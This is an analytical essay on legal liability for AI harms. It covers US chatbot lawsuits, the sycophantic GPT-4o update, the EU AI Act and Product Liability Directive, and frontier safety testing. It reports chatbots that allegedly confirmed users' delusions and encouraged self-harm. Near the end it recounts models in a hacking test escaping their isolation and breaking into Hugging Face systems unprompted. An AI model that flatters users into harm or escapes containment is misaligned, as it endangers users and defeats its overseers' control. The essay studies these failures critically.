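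Seven of the plaintiffs had asked for the grouping. They alleged that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn people about its risks. They also alleged that its design was defective because it stored intimate details about users in its memory, imitated human empathy, agreed excessively with users' feelings, pressured them to keep talking, and was available at all hours. Constant availability is a weak argument by itself, since crisis lines are also open at all hours. The argument is more persuasive when the features are combined, because software that stores details about a user in distress could confirm the same delusion every night.

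A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because Adams's estate was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026). He, too, did not need to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. But he noted that a claim about missing warnings depends on which risk OpenAI knew or should have known about, and that the risk to Soelberg might differ from the risk to his mother (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

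### Duty and foreseeability

A developer generally has a duty of care when its conduct creates a risk of physical injury, so establishing a duty is not usually the main obstacle to a lawsuit over a death, although courts can make exceptions for policy reasons. The duty is much narrower when the harm is only emotional or financial. For example, a chatbot might have sexual conversations with a child who is left severely distressed but physically unhurt, or an AI sales agent might defraud a customer. The victim could sue an employee who did the same but cannot sue a model, and the developer may owe the victim no duty under existing negligence law.

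Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and proposes to fill it by requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. A general duty to avoid causing distress would be too broad, because users could sue a developer for retiring a model they had grown attached to.

Foreseeability depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. OpenAI could not have foreseen the exact words that ChatGPT would send to Adam Raine, but it could have foreseen that some suicidal teenagers would confide in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The broader description is fairer, because negligence law does not require a defendant to predict every detail of an accident.

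OpenAI has a stronger argument where a user gives little sign of what he intends. A woman is suing the company over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Much of this defense will depend on what the shooter typed to ChatGPT.

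Opacity may also let developers claim that a model acted by itself in a way nobody chose. California limited this excuse in 2025 with a law that bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

### A safer design

No single part of a language model corresponds to a harmful reply, so a developer cannot replace a faulty part as an engineer can replace a weak axle with a stronger one. The developer can retrain the model to make such replies rarer, but retraining may also change its replies to people who were never in danger.

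Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm would have a strong reason to make its model refuse far too often, and a parent asking about a dose for a feverish child would then get no answer.

Plaintiffs therefore tend to criticise design choices that a jury can understand without any account of the network:

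| Alleged fault | Possible alternative | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No effective age check | Check ages and give minors a restricted version | Adults lose some privacy |
| The conversation continues after signs of suicidal intent | Stop the discussion, show crisis contacts or alert a person | A false alarm may cut off someone who needs to talk |
| Training rewards replies that users like | Reward accuracy and safety, and test for flattery | The model's behaviour changes for everyone |

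A developer can build the first two alternatives into ordinary software around the model. A 2025 California law on companion chatbots, which lets some injured people sue, takes the same approach. It requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind children to take breaks. These duties fall on the chatbot's operator, which may be a deployer using another company's model.

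OpenAI now has parental controls, break reminders and protections for minors, so it would struggle to argue that such features are impossible. Whether a jury hears about them may depend on whether the court treats the chatbot as a product. California does not let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) its Supreme Court held that this ban does not cover strict liability. Plaintiffs in California product cases also benefit from *Barker v. Lull* (1978). Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

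Experts could also compare two designs without explaining how either works. Suppose they rebuild a conversation up to its last message and have each design reply 1,000 times. The original system encourages self-harm in 60 replies, and the same system with a stopping rule does so in 2. This would be good evidence that the missing rule mattered, even if nobody could explain why the model wrote any of the 60 replies. The experts would need the same version of the model and the user's stored memories, and the developer may be the only one who has them. Courts would have to order developers to preserve models they would otherwise retire.

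### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

The experiment could show that the design made a harmful reply more likely, but not that the reply led to a death. A suicide usually has several causes, and nobody can find out what Adam Raine would have done if he had never used ChatGPT.

Judges sometimes relax this requirement when the defendant's carelessness is clear. Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could know whether a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages. Evidence of rushed testing could help the Raines in the same way, even on a strict liability claim. A court could more easily accept that ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death if OpenAI had known of the danger and cut short the tests that could have measured it.

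### An update that passed its tests

An update to GPT-4o provides rare public evidence of how a generative model can pass a developer's checks despite a serious fault. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the release, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. It made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter people and agree with them. ChatGPT also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

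OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update generally looked good in offline evaluations, which were run on prepared inputs. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to two versions, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

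The A/B tests could hardly have revealed the sycophancy, because they checked whether users liked the update, and users may prefer a model that flatters them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Epic made a similar mistake when it built its sepsis alarm around doctors' actions and tested it on scores that those actions had influenced.

The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions (Willison (2025)). This is easier to see in hindsight, because testers probably have vague worries about many updates, and a developer that acted on all of them might never release anything. But a vague worry is a good reason to design another test, and OpenAI already knew what it might test for.

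According to Franzen, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, and would give more weight to feedback from experienced testers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to change its training, let more users try models before release and widen its evaluations.

No specific rule required OpenAI to test for sycophancy before the update. But a developer that has identified a risk to its users has a moral duty to test for it, especially when the test is cheap and so many people use the product. A plaintiff harmed by the update could also cite the earlier discussions as evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

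A chatbot could get through 10,000 conversations in a dedicated test without a failure and still fail in as many as 30,000 of every 100 million conversations, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Short test conversations may also miss failures that appear only after a person has confided in a chatbot for months.

### A malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Proving that a developer tested carelessly is expensive. The plaintiff needs internal documents and an expert who can interpret them, and many of the people with the right knowledge have worked for the leading developers, hold their shares or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to make this easier:

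1. The plaintiff shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide.
2. The judge must then let the jury decide whether the developer was careless, even if the plaintiff has no other evidence of carelessness.
3. The jury may infer carelessness from the behaviour, but does not have to. The developer can respond with evidence of its precautions.
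4. The plaintiff still has to prove the injury and its cause.

In a stronger version, the developer would lose on the third step unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

The idea builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", an old rule for accidents that ordinarily happen because somebody was careless. For example, a passer-by hit by a barrel falling from a warehouse window doesn't have to show which worker dropped it. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

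Courts would need to define a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. Either definition would cover a chatbot that confirms a psychotic man's belief that his mother wants to kill him. But it is not obvious that a chatbot malfunctions by writing a cruel speech for a user who says it is for a novel, even if he is lying.

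Ramakrishnan considers the objection that plaintiffs who no longer have to investigate will uncover less about how developers behave. That would be a loss for other users, since lawsuits often expose dangers that regulators missed. But it seems unfair to make a bereaved family pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. Families would still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages.

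Gabriel Weil, another law professor, prefers strict liability. He argues that current science can neither predict nor prevent some failures, so a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence could still apply, because releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for the most extreme behaviour, but points out that product law covers only products that someone sells or distributes, so it would not apply to a model that harms an outsider while the developer uses it internally.

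The comparison to a falling barrel has another problem. A careful warehouse will almost never drop a barrel on a passer-by, so a single accident is strong evidence of carelessness. But a chatbot that holds billions of conversations will probably produce some terrible replies however careful its developer is. One such reply is therefore much weaker evidence of carelessness than the doctrine assumes, although months of them to the same user would be stronger evidence.

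The doctrine can still be justified despite this objection if its purpose is to make developers produce their records. OpenAI knows which tests it ran on GPT-4o, what the testers said and why it chose the release date, while a bereaved parent knows only what is on a child's phone. A developer that tested well can show the jury its records, and the jury can reject the inference.

Liability may also discourage developers from looking for harm, because a developer that searches its records for conversations with suicidal users could create evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause, but doubts that any change to liability can fully solve the problem. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts must also check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

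### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June, and its case also seeks to hold Altman personally liable (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

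OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

The states accuse OpenAI under consumer protection law of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. A state can usually win such a case by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers. Unlike the families, it usually does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. Internal test results could be important evidence, because a company that knows about a failure and still advertises its product as safe is in a much worse position than one that never promised safety.

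The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change ChatGPT and strengthen its protections. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, which seems to go far beyond correcting a misleading claim about a chatbot. The orders to change ChatGPT could matter most to users, because OpenAI could stop misleading people about safety by promising less, without changing the chatbot that teenagers use.

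## The European Union's rules for AI as a product

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, but the European Union largely settled the question with two laws it adopted in 2024. The AI Act sets out what developers must do before and after they sell certain AI systems. The Product Liability Directive makes them pay for some of the harm their software causes, even if they were careful.

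The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, and the Directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

### Which systems are high-risk

The Act calls developers "providers" and places its heaviest duties on those whose systems are high-risk. Some of these systems, including many medical devices, are products or safety components of products that already need an outside safety assessment under laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Others are high-risk because they are put to uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, which can seriously affect people's lives. A sepsis alarm would normally come under Annex I, and the software that scored CK under Annex III.

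A developer whose system is on the Annex III list can decide that it isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. New York's law on hiring tools showed that companies can use such discretion to avoid testing. The EU has better safeguards against this, because the developer must record its reasoning before the sale, register the system in an EU database and show the authorities its assessment on request.

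### What developers must test and disclose

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the Act. These are the main duties for high-risk systems:

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify risks, reduce them and test the system | Developer |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Developer |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions, including accuracy figures and known risks | Developer |
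| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy and maintain it | Developer |
| 43 | Show before the sale that the system meets the requirements | Developer |
| 72 | Monitor the system after the sale | Developer |
| 86 | Explain decisions to the people affected | Deployer |

Under Article 9, developers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The developer of a hiring tool might decide in advance that every age group's selection rate must be at least 0.8 times the highest group's. If testing then finds a ratio of 0.74, the developer can't quietly lower the threshold. The researchers in the Swedish mammography trial protected their result in the same way, by setting the acceptable rate of interval cancers beforehand.

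But the Act lets developers choose the thresholds, so they could set themselves an easy test. Epic could have promised a c statistic of at least 0.75 for its first sepsis alarm and passed by including scores calculated after doctors had started treatment. A regulator could object that this metric did not suit an early warning, but only if it noticed the problem in the documentation.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". The Act therefore does not ban opaque models, even for high-risk uses, and a developer can comply without being able to explain each result faithfully.

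Some systems keep learning after they are sold. A hiring tool, for example, might learn from the careers of people it helped to select but have no data on how the people it rejected would have done. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later ones in this way. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, much of which has to come from deployers.

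### Developers who assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Developers can assess almost all Annex III systems themselves, including those for hiring and credit scoring. Of these systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Products in Annex I follow the procedure that already applies to them, which for many medical devices involves a notified body.

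A hospital alarm may therefore get an outside check that the rules do not require for hiring software. In one respect, the check seems more important for hiring software. Doctors can eventually see that an alarm missed a patient's sepsis, but rejected applicants can rarely see that software scored older people unfairly, so they depend more on someone else having checked it.

Self-assessment is common in European product law, and it works reasonably well where a technical standard specifies exactly what to measure. A toy maker, for example, can drop a loose part into a cylinder of a specified size to find out whether a small child could choke on it. The AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*) also gives developers who follow an official "harmonised" standard a presumption of conformity, so a regulator that disagrees has to show what is wrong.

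CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing the standards for AI, fell behind schedule. Without standards, developers have to guess what accuracy a regulator will accept as "appropriate", and careless ones can claim that almost any figure is. Developers of biometric systems also lose the option of assessing themselves, which is open only to those who apply harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission.

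### The 2026 postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties six days before many of them were due to start:

| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
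| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union cited the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Member states should have designated these authorities by August 2025. Around the time of the amendment, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that only a few, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission whom to contact. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) points out that if the deadlines had not moved, companies would have had to show compliance without finished benchmarks.

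The same could happen again. The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on whether standards were available, but the final text dropped that condition. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Fixed dates at least prevent the standards bodies, where industry has strong influence, from delaying the law by working slowly.

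The postponement lets more high-risk systems qualify for the exemption in Article 111, which covers those on the market before the requirements apply unless their design later changes significantly. A developer that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports critics' concern about this gap. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers and banks have no such deadline.

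The exemption also gives developers a reason to keep an old design, even if a new one would be safer. Many will update their models anyway to stay competitive. It is not obvious, however, whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design.

The amendment added one strict rule for generative models, which applies from 2 December 2026. It bans systems for making sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer has not taken adequate precautions. A regulator can check for such images by entering requests and looking at the results, without an explanation of how the model produces them.

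### Whether the right to an explanation already applies

Article 86 applies when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision about a person. It gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

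The amendment did not change this text, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* confirms. The start date also stayed the same, because Article 86 is not among the sections on high-risk systems that now start later. People have formally had the right since 2 August 2026.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only the high-risk systems in Annex III, and Parliament and the Council postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 111 may also exempt deployers of existing systems, because it limits how the whole Act applies to operators of systems that reached the market before the new date, as every system in use today did. A deployer that refuses an explanation now therefore has a reasonable argument. A job applicant could reply that legislators could have postponed Article 86 and chose not to, and that Annex III plainly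 lists hiring software. No court seems to have decided the question.

Even if the right applies, the deployer may have trouble fulfilling it. Article 13, which requires developers to supply information for interpreting the output, does not take effect until December 2027. Until then, a deployer has to negotiate for this information in its contract.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, concludes that this excludes cases where people can get an explanation under the GDPR, as CK could. An essay from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact for this reason. But the GDPR right is clearest for decisions that software makes alone or nearly alone. At many employers,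 a recruiter reads a score and considers the applicant's letter before deciding. For an applicant rejected this way, Article 86 may be the only one of the two rights that helps.

BEUC wants official guidelines to encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. It also argues that an explanation should contain enough for a person to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to a regulator. That would require far more than the main reasons for a decision, because a breach might be poor training data or a missing test, and the deployer may know nothing about either.

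### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, and to include adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering.

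These duties began in August 2025, so developers of the most capable models must already test them, while most developers of hiring software do not yet have a duty to test under the Act. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that gives developers one way to show that they comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

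Article 55 concerns large-scale harm. It does not clearly require a developer to test how its model would respond to one suicidal teenager, but it could cover a fault that affects hundreds of millions of conversations. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o might have been such a fault.

A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the developer's duties for a high-risk system, but it may not know how the original developer trained or tested the model. The 2026 amendment therefore requires the original developer to share documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is generous because a sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

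### Software under the Product Liability Directive

Compensation for physical harm falls mainly under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability directive. The AI Act does not provide compensation. Article 4 of the Directive counts software as a product, and a recital quoted in DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The Directive applies whether people install the software or use it over the internet, but it does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

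According to the Directive's preamble, information is not a product, so nobody can use the Directive to sue over the contents of an e-book. The man who followed a chatbot's advice on a medicine could still face a dispute over whether his complaint concerns software or information. He would start from a stronger position than an American plaintiff, because the chatbot itself is clearly software.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. A developer that can still update its product cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

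Liability falls mainly on the developer. A hospital that only uses a model is not a manufacturer, although it may be liable for negligence under national law. It can become a manufacturer by building its own model, or by substantially modifying someone else's outside the original developer's control. A hospital that refits a sepsis alarm as its developer intended would probably not become a manufacturer, but one that retrained it to predict heart attacks might.

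### A claim over a wrong dose

A woman with diabetes uses an app that recommends insulin doses. A neural network calculates each dose from her blood sugar, her planned meal and her past records. She normally takes 6 units for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, but one evening the app recommends 18. She takes them, her blood sugar falls dangerously low, and she has a seizure and breaks her wrist. She loses €3,000 in earnings. The developer released the app in January 2027. Not even the developer's engineers can explain why the app recommended 18 units.

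Her claim would go through these steps:

1. **Defendant.** She can sue the app's developer. If it is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. If a fault in another company's model caused the error, that company may be liable too, but the app's developer cannot avoid paying her by blaming it.
2. **Damage.** Article 6 covers her injuries and the lost earnings that resulted from them. National law decides whether she can claim for pain.
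3. **Evidence.** Under Article 9 she needs enough facts to make her claim plausible. A screenshot of the recommendation and her hospital records would probably do. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, reports of similar errors and the app's log for that evening.
4. **Defect.** Article 10 requires her to prove that the app was defective, but offers her several presumptions.
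5. **Cause.** If she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury, provided the injury is typical of such a defect. Very low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin.
6. **Reply.** The developer can rebut any presumption or prove a defence.

The disclosure in the third step must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also order the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form instead of, for example, handing over a file of a billion weights.

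For the fourth step, the patient has four ways to obtain a presumption that the app was defective:

| Route | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required |
| Broken safety rule | The app breached a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of injury |
| Obvious malfunction | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the injury |
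| Complexity | Proving the defect is excessively difficult, and a defect is likely |

Her best argument is probably that the app obviously malfunctioned, because it tripled her usual dose for an ordinary meal. The postponement of the AI Act can affect her second route to compensation. If the developer never tested the app against a threshold set in advance, she could point to a breach of Article 9, but that duty does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, she would have to show a breach of other rules, such as those on medical devices.

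The fourth route exists largely because of opaque models. The Directive's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, mentions machine learning as a technology that can make proof excessively difficult. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make her case harder to prove.

She still has to show that a defect is likely. Her expert could run the same version of the app on slightly altered copies of her data. If it recommends 6 units for 59 grams of carbohydrate, 18 for 60 and 6 again for 61, something is very probably wrong with it, even though nobody knows what. How much the presumption helps her depends on where she sues. German courts normally require a judge to be convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely makes her task much easier. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not,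 so she may gain little there.

The developer might rebut the presumption with a log showing that she typed 180 grams by mistake, since 18 units would have been the right dose for that amount. She could answer that mistyping is foreseeable and that a safe app would have asked her to confirm a meal three times the usual size. If the court thinks she was partly to blame, it may reduce her compensation. But if a nurse had typed the wrong figure, the developer of a defective app would still owe her the full amount. Under the same rule, Tesla would have owed Dillon Angulo the full amount even though the driver was mostly at fault.

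The developer could also argue that a single mistake does not make a product defective. Suppose the app recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 times, and patients who do their own calculations make such an error once in 2,000 times. The app makes the error one-fiftieth as often. The Directive does not specify whether courts should judge the app by its average performance or by the dose that injured her. The second approach fits better with the presumption for obvious malfunctions, which would rarely help injured people if a good average could always defeat it. The CJEU also held in *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers under the old directive, that patients are entitled to expect particularly high safety from such devices. A good average is a strong reason to keep the app on the market, but the company can still compensate the few people the app injures.

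The patient can win without anyone finding out why the app recommended 18 units. This resembles the malfunction doctrine Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence cases, except that an American developer could defend itself by showing how carefully it had tested its model. Under the Directive, careful testing is not a defence in itself, because the patient does not have to prove carelessness.

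### If no test could have found the fault

Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, the developer does not have to pay if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Public health insurance may then cover the patient's hospital treatment, but she would probably not recover all her lost earnings or receive anything for her pain. Member states may compensate such people through special schemes, but the Directive does not require them to.

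In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the CJEU interpreted the same defence in the old directive as referring to the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went on sale. A developer therefore can't rely on its own ignorance, a small budget or the usual practice in its industry.

Much depends on how a court describes the defect. A court could describe it narrowly, as the app recommending 18 units for one exact combination of inputs, and perhaps no reasonable test would have found that. But if the defect is that the app sometimes recommends a dangerous dose without a warning, every competent developer knows that neural networks can make such errors. The preamble supports the broader description, since it says that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

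Software is also much faster to test than cars. At 1,000 simulated meals a second, a computer could test 30 million in a little over eight hours. If it found no dangerous doses, the rule of three would put their rate below about 1 in 10 million for meals like the simulated ones. The test would need a way to recognise a dangerous dose, but a simple limit based on the patient's usual doses would have caught this one. The developer of an app like this would therefore struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault.

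The defence is more plausible if the harm was unknown to science, for example because the app interacts badly with a new drug that affects blood sugar in a way nobody has yet observed. Even then, a developer that still controls the app through updates may lose the defence as new knowledge emerges, so it has to keep up with research and users' complaints.

Whether a patient receives compensation for a given fault may also depend on the country. Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products under the old directive. States can also introduce new exclusions for particular categories of product if these are proportionate and in the public interest.

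Supporters of the defence argue that companies would hold back useful products if they had to pay for faults nobody could have found. This is not very persuasive for a dosing app, because the developer can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, while a patient can hardly plan for a danger that science has not discovered.

### Why a refused applicant cannot use the Directive

Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover the refusal of a loan or job. According to the preamble, purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim. The diabetic patient can therefore recover €3,000 in lost earnings because the loss resulted from an injury, but an applicant who misses out on a €30,000 salary because of a faulty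 score can recover none of it under the Directive.

Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A teenager who developed a diagnosed illness because of a chatbot might therefore have a claim even without a physical injury. American negligence law often gives little protection in such cases.

In 2022, the Commission tried to help refused applicants by proposing a separate AI Liability Directive. The proposal covered fault-based claims, including discrimination claims where national law allowed them. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused a system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

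The proposal's main value to an applicant was the disclosure of evidence, though she would still have had to prove somebody's fault. Under existing EU equality law, once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. But she may never find those facts, because the CJEU held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to see whom the employer hired or why, although a court may take the employer's refusal to say into account.

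### Whether product law can protect rights

Some scholars doubt that product law is a suitable way to protect people from discrimination and other violations of their rights. In an early version of this criticism, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that much of the real rule-making would happen in private standards bodies, where consumer and civil rights groups have little influence.

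A standard can specify how much force a seat belt must withstand, and engineers can largely settle the number. A standard for hiring software could likewise set a minimum impact ratio. A minimum of 0.8 would allow a tool that selects 50 of every 100 men to select only 40 of every 100 women. But whether that is acceptable is a political and legal question, and a developer that met the standard might still lose a discrimination case. Judges also usually look at the circumstances when deciding whether an interference with someone's rights is justified, and a developer cannot know those circumstances when it certifies a product for thousands of customers.

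The Act partly addresses this problem by giving some duties to deployers. Public authorities that use high-risk systems, and companies that use them to assess credit or price certain kinds of insurance, must first assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. Affected people's right to an explanation was also added late. The Commission's original proposal did not include it, and BEUC was among those who campaigned for it.

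These criticisms are good reasons to supplement product law, but not to abandon it, because an applicant cannot assert her rights against a bias she doesn't know about. A developer that tests its model before selling it can find a fault that affects thousands of people like her. The more serious weakness is that developers of hiring and credit software will assess themselves, possibly without a standard, and no outside body will check whether they chose a meaningful test.

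### Industry's concerns and national laws

During negotiations on the Directive, business groups objected that the presumptions would in effect make companies prove their innocence, and that disclosure would expose trade secrets and encourage American-style litigation. The final text partly meets these objections. A claimant must first make her case plausible, and complexity alone does not create a presumption. But the developer of an opaque model may struggle to rebut a presumption, because it may not know why its product failed either. The developer therefore has a reason to keep detailed logs and test results, or to choose a model that its engineers can understand.

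Companies that make medical devices and machinery also complained that the AI Act duplicated safety rules they already followed. The 2026 amendment moved most rules for AI in machinery into the law on machinery. It also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties for other products if existing laws protect people at least as well. This could save work without reducing safety if the other laws require someone to test the model.

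The AI Act applies directly throughout the EU, but member states have to write the Directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. States sometimes miss such deadlines, and France adopted the 1985 directive only in 1998, almost ten years late. A similar delay would matter to the diabetic patient because people generally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. If her country had not yet passed its law when she sued, the court would have to interpret the older national rules in line with the Directive as far as possible, but those rules may not allow it to order disclosure or presume a defect. She might then have to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

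## Safety evaluation of the most capable models

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because the model had done badly in the company's safety tests. OpenAI had written the tests, chosen the standard and made the decision. Other developers of the most capable models do much the same, although the European Union and several American states now regulate parts of the process.

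The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company runs a broad set of tests and works with a variety of outside testers. The index gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### From training to release

A language model can do damage while its developer is testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to show their full abilities. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

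OpenAI then tightened its procedures, which it describes in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. A detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) sets out three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next one:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
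| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Release | The public and other organisations | The model's own good behaviour, filters and later investigation |

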